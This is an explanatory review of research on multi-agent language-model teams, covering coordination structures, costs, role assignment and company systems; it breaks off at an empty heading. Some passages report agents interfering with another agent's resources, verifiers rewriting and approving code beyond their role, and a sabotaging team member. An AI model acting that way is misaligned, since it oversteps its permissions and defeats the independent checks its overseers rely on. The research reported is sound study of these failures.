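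Pairing agents can create errors that neither made at first. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Poor correction and poor group decisions accounted for more of the failures than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many problems appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Sometimes the majority suppressed one agent's correct answer. A reviewer who reads a colleague's confident conclusion before checking the work may therefore be a weaker safeguard than one who starts from the original request.

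Stronger models can also hide a breakdown in the team, because each agent can solve the whole task alone. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) took teams whose structure an algorithm had tuned for one subject and tested them on others. In one example, an agent whose role was to extract legal text calculated the efficiency of an engine. In another, a validator ignored the work it was supposed to check and solved the problem again itself. A model judge assigned 100 traces to Cemri and colleagues' categories, and 59.1% of the failures concerned roles or the flow of information. That figure is not comparable with the 1.5% for disobeyed roles, because it combines six categories and the researchers deliberately gave the teams unfamiliar subjects.

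So and colleagues also scored how closely each agent's output matched its role and how much it differed from the other agents' output. This score barely correlated with whether the final answer was correct. Yet when they gave teams roles designed for another subject, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points. Role descriptions affected the answers, as they had in ChatDev, but a correct answer was poor evidence that the agents had kept to their roles.

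The models in these follow-up studies were already behind the leading ones by late 2026. Kanchi tested more recent models on whether an agent under competitive pressure would interfere with resources assigned to another agent. Earlier models did so in nine out of ten trials, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 apparently never did in 100. The newer models were much better at staying within a role that permissions alone did not enforce, although their true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%.

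## Five ways of coordinating agents compared

MetaGPT and ChatDev differ in their roles, prompts and rules for ending a conversation, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of who may talk to whom. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate this effect by giving agents the same models, tools and task instructions and changing only the structure of the team. Their 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one structure and one benchmark.

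### Who may talk to whom

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, normally with three workers each.

| Structure | Who may send messages to whom | How the result comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody, since one agent does everything | The agent works until it has an answer |
| Independent | Each worker only to a final collector | The collector joins the workers' answers without comparing them |
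| Centralised | Each worker only to the orchestrator, which can reply | The orchestrator hands out parts, checks the results and combines them, over up to five rounds |
| Decentralised | Every worker to every other | The workers debate for three rounds and look for agreement |
| Hybrid | Workers to the orchestrator and, to a limited extent, to each other | The orchestrator decides after the workers have also compared notes |

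A worker in an independent team has a good deal of autonomy over its part, but nobody corrects its mistakes. A worker in a centralised team takes direction from the orchestrator. The organisation can then check the work in one place, but the orchestrator's misunderstandings can affect all of it.

The nine models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered financial analysis, web research, office tasks, crafting objects in Minecraft, repairing software and working at the command line.

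### How equal the budgets were

A team of three might beat a single agent just because it does three times as much computing. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues matched total reasoning at an average of 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Three workers who share that budget equally have 1,600 tokens each, and they also have to read and write messages. Kim and colleagues report that they also matched the maximum number of steps, by giving the single agent more rounds of reasoning.

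Some of the paper's other figures do not fit its description of matched budgets. The listed settings allow a single agent 10 steps but a centralised team up to 45, with three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds. The paper also reports about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens for centralised teams as for single agents. Their success rates were almost the same, so with equal budgets their successes per 1,000 tokens should have been too. Perhaps the matched total leaves out some of the text that teams produce. If teams did use more computing, their losses are stronger evidence against them, but part of their gains may be due to the extra computing.

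### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead as

$$O = \frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}},$$

where $T$ is the average number of turns, each consisting of some reasoning and a response. They sometimes describe the overhead as a count of messages between agents. But independent workers send each other no messages and still have an overhead of 58%, and all four published percentages match the increase in turns.

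| Structure | Average turns | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

On average, a centralised team took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded about as often. A hybrid team took six times as many turns as a single agent.

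Larger teams cost disproportionately more. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns to the number of agents $n$ and obtained

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724},$$

which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. Their own test of team size only partly supports this. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

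### Crafting a wall and analysing a merger

The averages don't show how greatly results differ between tasks. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
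| Command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |

Across all tasks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%, but without financial analysis it would be about −15%.

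The traces help to explain the contrast. In one Minecraft task, the agent has to make a wall from blocks of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent did this in three turns, by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team divided the task into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, although looking it up takes a single step. Another checked the inventory, which all the agents could already see. The third did the crafting, the only job that needed doing. The messages between them used up budget that a single agent could have used for the task.

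In a financial task about a merger, the single agent searched the web for news, looked briefly at the companies' official filings, and then followed one lead after another, covering too little overall. In the centralised team, one agent studied news and regulation, a second studied the filings, and a third studied the effects on the companies' operations. The orchestrator combined their findings. None of the workers had to wait for another, and each could study its own material in more depth.

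Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, illustrates both cases with simple calculations. Suppose a coding task has three steps that must be done in order, at 100 tokens each. A single agent uses 300 tokens. If three agents take one step each, there are two handovers. At each one, the sender might use 25 tokens on a message and the receiver 20 on working out what the message leaves out, bringing the total to 390. The extra 90 tokens are wasted unless one of the agents knows or can do something that the others can't. By contrast, three separate eight-minute investigations take a single agent 24 minutes. Three agents can finish them in 10 if assigning the work and combining the results takes two minutes. Banu points out that the gain in financial analysis was in success, not speed, so it does not directly confirm the second calculation.

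Kim and colleagues give each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, but the score is a poor tool for predicting whether a team of agents will help with a task. Financial analysis scores 0.407 and crafting 0.419, yet teams had opposite effects on them. The score also depends partly on how badly teams did. Kim and colleagues attribute the opposite effects to whether the work divides into separate parts, which a company would have to judge for itself. Paying a refund mostly does not divide, because the eligibility check has to come before the payment. Investigating a suspicious claim might, because separate agents could go through the delivery records, the customer's earlier refunds and the photographs of the damage.

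### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success from properties of the model, the task and the team. In this equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,x,$$

where $x$ is the single agent's success rate on the task, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at $x = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, more agents tend to help, and above it they tend to do harm. This makes sense, because a team's overhead remains while the number of failures it could prevent shrinks.

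On software repair and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether a team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. The test was rather lenient because Kim and colleagues compared the single agent with the best of the four teams in each case, whereas a company has to choose a structure before it sees the results. If the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead, the rule is correct in 13 of 16 cases, based on the published success rates.

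Each of these success rates also comes from only 20 tasks, so one task is worth five percentage points and the 95% confidence intervals extend about 20 points either way. GPT-5 nano solved 25% of the command-line tasks alone and 30% in its best team, a difference of one task. When a single agent scores low by chance, it is more likely to fall below 45% and the teams look better by comparison, so some apparent support for the rule would arise by chance.

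The statistical case for the threshold is weak too. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term on which the rule depends (coefficient −0.236) was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor on its own, and they treat this as confirmation of the rule. But its coefficient is positive, so it shows only that all structures do better on tasks that a single agent does well. They present the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure, not a universal law, but even that seems to claim more than the evidence supports.

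The full equation has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, meaning that it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations that Kim and colleagues held back when fitting it. The figure was 0.513 in the first version of the study, which used four benchmarks. A much simpler equation that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measurements of overhead, messages and errors add very little.

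Kim and colleagues report that the equation identifies the best structure for 87% of held-back configurations. It did worse in web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but it was not the best for any of them. The 45% rule fit these results better. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 45% of tasks alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The exact figure of 45% deserves little weight, but a company could reasonably conclude that it should try a single agent first and add others only if that agent often fails.

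### What the 17-fold figure measures

The study is probably best known for two other numbers. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google's research site, Kim and Liu (2026) write that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator limited this to 4.4 times. They describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result. A manager could easily conclude from this that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent.

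That is impossible on these benchmarks, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, and even a team that failed every task would fail only about 1.9 times as often (1/0.534). Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often as single agents. In the revision, Kim and colleagues say failed tasks rose by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

Kim and colleagues keep 17.2 and 4.4 as a separate measure, estimated from the tokens in the traces. It is meant to capture the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. The measure is hard to interpret because the independent teams have the highest value, even though their workers do not coordinate and had no recorded coordination failures. Once the equation included the other measures of coordination, this factor had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.66), but its combination with the single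 agent's success rate had a small effect.

A simple bound, which Banu derives, leads to the same conclusion from another direction. Suppose $n$ workers each do one part of a job, each makes an error with probability $p$, and a single error spoils the whole. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \underbrace{p + p + \dots + p}_{n} = np.$$

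This holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are, the exact probability is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Now add a checker that catches a share $d$ of each worker's errors, and assume that the team repairs whatever the checker catches. The chance that a worker's error survives is then $p(1-d)$, and

$$P(\text{failure}) \le np(1-d).$$

Suppose three agents at the refund desk examine the order, the policy and the fraud records, and each is wrong in 2% of cases. At most 6% of decisions then contain an error, or 5.9% if the errors are independent. A checker that catches three quarters of the errors reduces the maximum to 1.5%.

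Dividing both bounds by $p$ gives the largest possible ratio of the failure rate to one worker's error rate, which is $n$ without a checker and $n(1-d)$ with one. A 17.2-fold rise would therefore take at least 18 workers, but the independent teams had three. Four workers can raise the failure rate at most fourfold, so they could not produce a 4.4-fold rise even if their checker caught nothing. The trace figures must measure something other than the chance of failure, and Banu also warns against putting them into the formula. For example, the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 does not mean that an orchestrator catches about 74% of errors.

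In the bound, $p$ is the chance of an error in one part of the job, so a single agent that did all three parts with the same error rate would fail as often as three unchecked workers. The bound is therefore not an argument against teams. Adding parts raises the risk, whoever does them, and checking lowers it. The formula also assumes that the checker never rejects correct work and adds no mistakes of its own, which is optimistic for a language model.

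Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence on checking. They sorted the errors in their traces into categories based partly on those of Cemri and colleagues. Agents that worked alone left out information they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Coordination failures, such as two agents misreading each other's messages, occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. An orchestrator therefore seems to prevent some errors, but letting workers also talk to each other seems to create new ones.

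In web research, Kim and colleagues tested centralised teams that combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. For all three companies, teams did better with a weak orchestrator and strong workers than the other way round. The gaps were only two to five percentage points on 100 tasks, so this is at most a hint that a more capable orchestrator does not make up for weaker workers.

### Tests on later models

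Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on work much like the refund desk's, using simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They announced their analysis plan beforehand. Their centralised team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and an adviser on company policy. They limited how much text the team could generate, based on how much a single agent had used. The six models were small or mid-sized, and some, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were newer than any in the original study.

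The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that met the study's technical standards, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team did 28 percentage points worse on average. In two combinations, the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a gain from using a team, but the team did 13 and 22 points worse. Without the limit on text, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

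This is good evidence that a weak single agent is not a sufficient reason to build a team. It is weaker evidence about centralised teams in general, because this team had a serious handicap. The orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used. When the orchestrator ordered a change to the database, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the experiment with it. The results also depended on which model played the simulated customer. In one combination near the 45% mark, the team tied with the single agent when one model played the customer and won by 10 points when another did. The results varied too much for Yang and Shi to determine whether teams do relatively worse as single agents improve.

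Other recent work supports both sides. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams equal budgets for thinking, on questions whose answers require several linked facts, and found single agents better. *Agensh* (2026) instead gave them equal time, with six hours for agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to complete each of five demanding software tasks. One agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, 8 agents passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%. This gain fits the rule, since the single agent was far below 45%. The experiment shows that a company short of time can get somewhat better results by adding agents. But 128 agents can do far more computing in six hours than one can, so it does not show that a team makes better use of the same resources.

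Later systems may also have lower overheads than the 2025 ones. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. Total output grew more slowly than the number of agents. According to the fitted curves, 16 agents wrote about 4.5 times as much as one agent on a security benchmark and 7 times as much on web research. Three team sizes are too few to predict what would happen with 100 agents. In the agent organisations that *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes, the number of public messages grew faster than the number of agents, while code output grew more slowly.

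Sun and colleagues' puzzles suggest that stronger models lose less performance when they have to share information, which reduces the drawback of using a team. But stronger models also solve more tasks alone, which leaves teams less to add. None of these tests used the leading models of late 2026, so it is uncertain which effect is now larger. The second is probably larger on routine work, where a single agent already succeeds most of the time.

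### Success and consistency

Kim and colleagues measured how often each structure succeeded, but not whether a team gives the same result when it repeats a task. Their variability figures compare only different models and structures. The nearly equal success rates of single agents and centralised teams therefore do not show which fails more predictably.

*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a little evidence on this question, from three runs each of a single agent and of small, medium and large teams on 89 tasks. With GPT-5 mini, the single agent solved 38 tasks at least once, the medium team 47 and the large team 39. Of the tasks each of these systems solved at least once, it solved fewer than half in all three runs. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, the single agent and the small team each solved two tasks in all three runs, and the larger teams only one each. A medium-sized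 team could therefore solve more tasks occasionally, but there is no sign that extra agents made the system dependable.

Variation between runs also makes it harder to trust small differences between structures. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) compared two ways for agents to share records of failed attempts, and a third version with no sharing. When agents first attempt a task, there are no records to share, so all three versions should perform alike. On 100 shop tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, the two sharing methods still differed by 18 percentage points on first attempts. In a second round, they differed by 3 points in the opposite direction. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy stress that the size of this variation depends on the model and the benchmark.

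The 28-point gain in financial analysis and the losses of 22 to 40 points in crafting are too large to be due to chance, especially as they are averages over nine models. The gains of about three points in web research and office tasks could easily be due to chance.

Success rates are also a poor measure of whether agents stay within their limits. Yang and Shi divided the work partly to stop improper changes to the database, such as a refund that the policy forbids. In their test conversations, the team did not make measurably fewer of these changes than the single agent, and it more often ran out of budget or did nothing. A shop may still want separate agents for reading and paying so that it can give them different permissions, even if the team solves no more complaints than a single agent.

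## Assigned roles against roles the agents choose

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tested whether language-model agents do better when they choose their own roles than when an orchestrator assigns them. Dochkina concluded that they do, provided the model is capable and the agents take turns. Dochkina argues that fixed roles copy a human limitation, because people need retraining to change jobs and language models do not.

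### Four ways to divide the work

The agents worked on invented business tasks at four levels of difficulty. A third-level task, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, covers at least three fields and takes 10 to 20 steps, some of which depend on earlier ones. Fourth-level tasks add conflicting interests, such as those of a chief executive, the lawyers and the head of finance, and have no single correct answer.

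Suppose eight agents have to write the security plan. Under the Coordinator protocol, one agent reads the task and gives each of the others a role, such as network specialist or legal adviser. They then all work at the same time.

Under Sequential, the agents take turns in a fixed order. The first picks a role and writes its contribution. The second reads this, picks a role that still seems missing, and adds its own part. An agent that finds nothing useful to add may abstain.

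In the first round of Broadcast, all the agents announce the roles they intend to take. In the second, they read each other's announcements, make their final choices and do the work. Two agents that announced "network specialist" may both switch, leaving nobody in that role. Under Shared, the agents see which roles everyone took in earlier tasks, but they choose at the same time, without seeing each other's current choices, so several may do the same work.

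| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent knows about the others | Model calls for 8 agents | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent | The coordinator's plan | 9 | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in turn | The finished work of earlier agents | 8 | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after announcements | What the others intend to do | 16 | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent, all at once | Roles from earlier tasks | 8 | 0.503 |

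A model judge gave each result 1 to 4 points for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the score is

$$Q = \frac{s_{\text{accuracy}} + s_{\text{completeness}} + s_{\text{coherence}} + s_{\text{readiness}}}{16}.$$

The pilot used GPT-4.1-mini on third- and fourth-level tasks. In a later test, 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on third-level tasks. Sequential scored 0.875 (14.0 out of 16 points) and Coordinator scored 0.767 (12.3 points), a difference of about 0.4 points per criterion. DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 also scored higher under Sequential, by about 12%.

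Sequential is slow with large teams because each agent has to wait for all the earlier ones. It also requires a lot of reading. If each of 16 agents reads every contribution made before its turn, they do 120 readings in total.

### Free choice or finished work?

Sequential and Coordinator differ in more than who chooses the roles. Sequential agents can read the work earlier agents have finished, but the coordinator's agents cannot, because they all work at once. A later Sequential agent could fill gaps and avoid repetition even if someone else had assigned its role. Dochkina's paper reports no comparison with a team that works in a fixed order with assigned roles. That comparison would be needed to separate the effect of choosing roles from the effect of reading earlier work.

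The pilot suggests that seeing other agents' finished work matters more than choosing roles. Agents under Broadcast and Shared also chose their own roles, yet they scored well below the coordinator's agents. Dochkina attributes Sequential's success to the information each agent gets, which supports taking turns more than dropping assigned roles.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, found similar problems when agents choose at the same time. They gave 20 programming subtasks to teams of up to five agents, and either assigned the subtasks in advance or let the agents claim them. At the median, teams with assigned work finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, and teams that claimed their own work finished 0.88 times as fast. The teams that claimed their own work also failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for assigned teams,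 because agents overwrote each other's files or started on a part before the code it needed existed. Assigned teams did lose more time waiting for their slowest member. The pattern in speed and failed tests held for each model, including the fairly capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. Three agents worked on competition mathematics in a fixed order, either as planner, executor and reviewer or with identical prompts. Without roles, all three agents gave their own final answer in at least 85% of first rounds, compared with at most 12% with roles. The agent team's first submitted answer was about as accurate without roles as with them for two models, and five percentage points more accurate without them for the third. Assigned roles therefore did not make first answers more accurate. The agents without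 roles mostly solved the same problem one after another instead of finding a better way to divide the work.

### Which models benefit

Dochkina also compared free and fixed roles in teams of eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.574 with fixed roles and 0.594 with free ones, a gain of 3.5%. GLM-5 scored 0.574 with fixed roles and 0.519 with free ones, a loss of 9.6%. Dochkina infers that models need a certain level of ability before they benefit from choosing their own roles, and that weaker models do better with a rigid structure.

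This is weak evidence for a threshold. The gain is about 0.3 of a point out of 16 and the loss about 0.9, and Dochkina gives neither the number of runs nor a significance test for this comparison. Other results in the same paper count against one. GLM-5 gained 12% under Sequential, where it also chose its own roles, and the small GPT-4.1-mini did best under Sequential too. Dochkina writes that models below the threshold abstain too often, but GLM-5 abstained in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 8.6% for Claude. Whether a model benefits from freedom seems to depend at least partly on what its agents can see when they choose.

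There is better evidence that the right structure depends in some way on the model. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) tests seven team structures modelled on historical governments. All seven assign roles, so the experiment varies who has authority but does not test the effect of letting agents choose their own roles. One structure, based on Tang-dynasty China, has a reviewer that can send a plan back to the planner.

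| Model | Alone | Tang structure | Best structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.1% | 88.2% | 88.2% (Tang) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 21.6% | 67.3% (a sequence without review) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8% | 27.2% | 87.7% (parallel groups) |

The reviewer helped MiniMax but not Kimi, although Kimi was the weakest of the three models when working alone. Weaker models therefore don't always benefit from more control, so a company can't choose a team's structure from a model's general ability. It may have to test the team again whenever it changes models.

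Stronger models also don't reliably work out who should lead. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss questions without assigned roles. On standard benchmarks, teams drawn from models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. At the larger gap, a team whose best member scored 80% would score about 47%. Telling the agents who the expert was did not solve the problem, because they tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views. Compromising also protected the teams from a member instructed to sabotage the answer.

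This difficulty didn't arise in Dochkina's main comparisons, because every agent in a team ran the same model and none had more expertise than the others. The experiments also predate the leading models of late 2026, which may be better at deferring to an expert or dividing work.

### One judge and many set-ups

Sequential's lead over Coordinator is unlikely to be due to chance. Dochkina made many comparisons without formally correcting for them, but the main differences have p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant after a correction for 20 comparisons. Sequential also led with three models in the later test, on 120 tasks each.

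It is less clear how far the result applies outside the experiment. The tasks are synthetic, and no person graded the answers. Dochkina acknowledges that model judges may prefer longer answers. This could favour Sequential, because its later agents can extend and polish what the others wrote. Dochkina, the paper's only author, planned to release the code and data only on acceptance, so outsiders could not check the results when the paper appeared.

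In *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, Kanamarlapudi and K (2026) show that which method ranks best can depend on the judge. They compared 12 ways for agents to design software and used three models to grade 520 runs. All three judges put the same two methods last, both of which merged independent designs, but they disagreed about the best. Claude Opus 4.6 preferred a harsh reviewer that demanded rewrites, while the other two preferred a reviewer from a different model family. One of those two judges was the same model as the reviewer it favoured. The leading methods scored similarly, so these disagreements don't cast much doubt on a gap as large as Dochkina's, but they are a reason to use several judges.

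Dochkina's scores also vary a good deal between set-ups. With 32 agents in fixed structures, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689. Claude scored higher under Sequential, which Dochkina takes as a sign that strong models benefit most from freedom, while DeepSeek fell from 0.978 in the fixed structures to 0.829 under Sequential. Both changes are weak evidence about the effect of freedom, because the number of agents and the mix of tasks also differed.

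### 5,006 role names

Teams of eight agents used 5,006 different role names during the experiments. Dochkina's role stability index, which measures how much agents keep the same roles from task to task, fell to nearly zero, meaning that agents kept taking new roles. In one set of ten tasks, 16 Claude agents working under Sequential used 115 role names.

Dochkina presents this as flexibility, but it also means nobody can predict which agent will do what in the better-scoring system. A manager knows the order in which the agents will work and what each can read, but not which agent, if any, will examine the legal risks of the security plan.

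The number of role names probably exaggerates how much the work changes, since "security architect" and "cloud security architect" would count as two roles. Language-model agents can also keep stable roles. In another part of the study, agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks that matched those profiles. Their role stability was 0.750 in teams of four and 0.906 in teams of 64.

Results can be steady even when roles change. In Kanamarlapudi and K's comparison of 12 methods, a team whose three members took turns as leader had the least variable scores, with a standard deviation of 0.080 on a five-point scale. However, the researchers had scheduled the turns, so the leader of each round was predictable. Dochkina does not report how much each protocol's results vary when the same task is repeated. A manager would need to know this before accepting unpredictable roles in return for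 better work.

### When it matters who does the work

A company that wants a draft security plan can have an expert read it, and may not care which agent wrote which paragraph. The same is true of a company that wants a program it can test thoroughly. Letting agents choose their own roles has few drawbacks in these cases, as long as somebody examines the result before anyone relies on it.

At the refund desk, roles come with permissions. If the agents choose for each complaint which of them reads it and which pays the refund, every agent must be able to get access to the payment service. An agent that has just read a fraudster's message might then also send the money.

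The shop could still allow some choice by letting any agent take any role, while using software to prevent the same agent from both deciding on a complaint and paying it. It would not need to name the agents for each duty beforehand. The trace would also show which agent made a mistake, but preventing the next one would be harder because there may be no standing role description to correct.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that teams with similar success rates can differ in who does the work. In each team, a planner reads the full requirements, an executor writes the code and a verifier approves it. In one version, only prompts separated these roles. In another, the software restricted each agent's access to files and tools. Over 400 valid runs, the two versions had statistically indistinguishable success rates, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times in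 the prompt-only version and 72 times in the restricted one.

A company that only wants working code has little reason to prefer enforced or unenforced roles. One that needs an independent check should enforce them, because a verifier that rewrites code ends up approving its own work. But enforcing roles does not make the check reliable. In a related *TeamBench* experiment with enforced roles, verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed automatic tests.

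### Titles that carry a decision

In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (July 2026), Chen, Song and colleagues built a system that let them change a team's roles without changing the procedure that combines its work. They labelled one agent "accountable" for the result and moved the label between a chair and a critic, which ran on different models.

Two of the procedures, voting and debate, never use the label, so moving it should have had no effect. Average scores over three repeats stayed within 0.04 of each other, but single runs differed by about 0.17, which shows how much chance affects scores based on only ten questions. Chen and colleagues also report differences of up to 0.20 between whole organisations, but these come from single runs and are barely larger than 0.17.

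In a third procedure, the agent labelled accountable writes the final answer. Moving that label from the chair to the critic improved answers to questions that combine several facts in all three repeats, by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three improvements out of three would happen by chance one time in eight, so the evidence is modest, but a real effect is plausible because moving the label changed which model wrote the answer. With other models in the roles, the effect reversed.

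Chen and colleagues agree with Dochkina that the best arrangement depends on the model. A role can matter a good deal when the procedure attaches a decision to it, so their results don't support dropping roles in general. The results also don't show that teams are worth having, because no procedure clearly beat the best single model. The researchers propose software that learns which procedure to use for each task. It beat every fixed procedure in a simulation that used quality scores they had set themselves. A company that adopted it would gain flexibility but know less about how its agents would handle the next task.

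Yang and colleagues found a larger effect from letting one role, the reviewer, decide when to submit an answer. Answers went to an evaluator that had the solution and returned a hint if the answer was wrong. With gemma-4 as the model, teams with roles corrected 22% of their wrong first answers, compared with 61% for teams without roles. The reviewer often refused to submit, so its team received fewer hints. When the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every round, the correction rate rose from 20% to 61% on a subset of 400 problems. The reviewer's veto had caused most of the drop in corrections, and the division of labour seems to have had little effect.

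The refund desk has no evaluator with access to the right answer, and a wrong payment is hard to recover. A reviewer that holds back doubtful refunds might therefore be worth the delay. Yang and colleagues also tried to enforce the roles with strict message formats, but 8% to 17% of those runs never finished, mainly because agents kept producing messages that the software rejected.

### Claiming tasks from a shared plan

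Agents can use a shared plan to choose their own work. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent listed the tasks and the dependencies between them. Worker agents could claim any task that was ready and add new ones they discovered. The lead could take back a task from a slow worker. The software processed changes one at a time, so two agents could not claim the same task.

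| Team | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared list that agents can change | 80% |
| Agents coordinate as equals | 74% |
| Leader assigns the tasks | 70% |
| Task list fixed at the start | 58% |
| MetaGPT's fixed roles | 34% |

The lead over the team of equals could be due to chance (p = 0.16), but agents with the shared list overwrote each other's work about 4 times per run instead of 35. The list that agents could change was no more accurate than the fixed one when the task description already named all the parts to build. It did better in data analysis and debugging, where agents discover much of the work as they go.

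A manager still can't predict which worker will take a task, but can see at any moment who has it. The refund desk could use such a list for investigating suspicious claims, as long as the software let only the paying agent take payment tasks.

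## Coding and research teams run by AI companies

Companies that sell AI models and coding tools have run much larger teams of agents than most researchers have tested. Anthropic, Cognition and Cursor have published detailed accounts of how their agents coordinate and what went wrong. Each company chose which projects to describe, and nearly all the accounts lack a control group, such as a single agent with the same budget. The accounts are good evidence that a failure can happen or that an arrangement can work, but weak evidence of how often either happens.

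### A lead agent and its searchers

Anthropic's Research feature answers questions by searching the web and a user's own documents. In June 2025, the company's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described how it works. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window (the text a model can take in at once), because anything beyond 200,000 tokens would be cut off. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each a separate part of the question. Each subagent searches, assesses the results and searches again before reporting back. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether to start more subagents. Once the lead agent has enough information, another agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

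On an internal Anthropic test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team split up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Anthropic does not give the scores or the number of questions. If 90.2% is a relative gain and the maximum score is 100%, the single agent scored at most 52.6%, which left a team plenty of room to improve. The gain fits Kim and colleagues' controlled comparison, in which an orchestrator helped most with financial research that could be divided into separate parts.

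The team also used more computing power. According to Anthropic, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. On a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. A single agent given as many tokens might therefore close some of the performance gap, although its context window would fill up sooner.

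### Small changes with large effects

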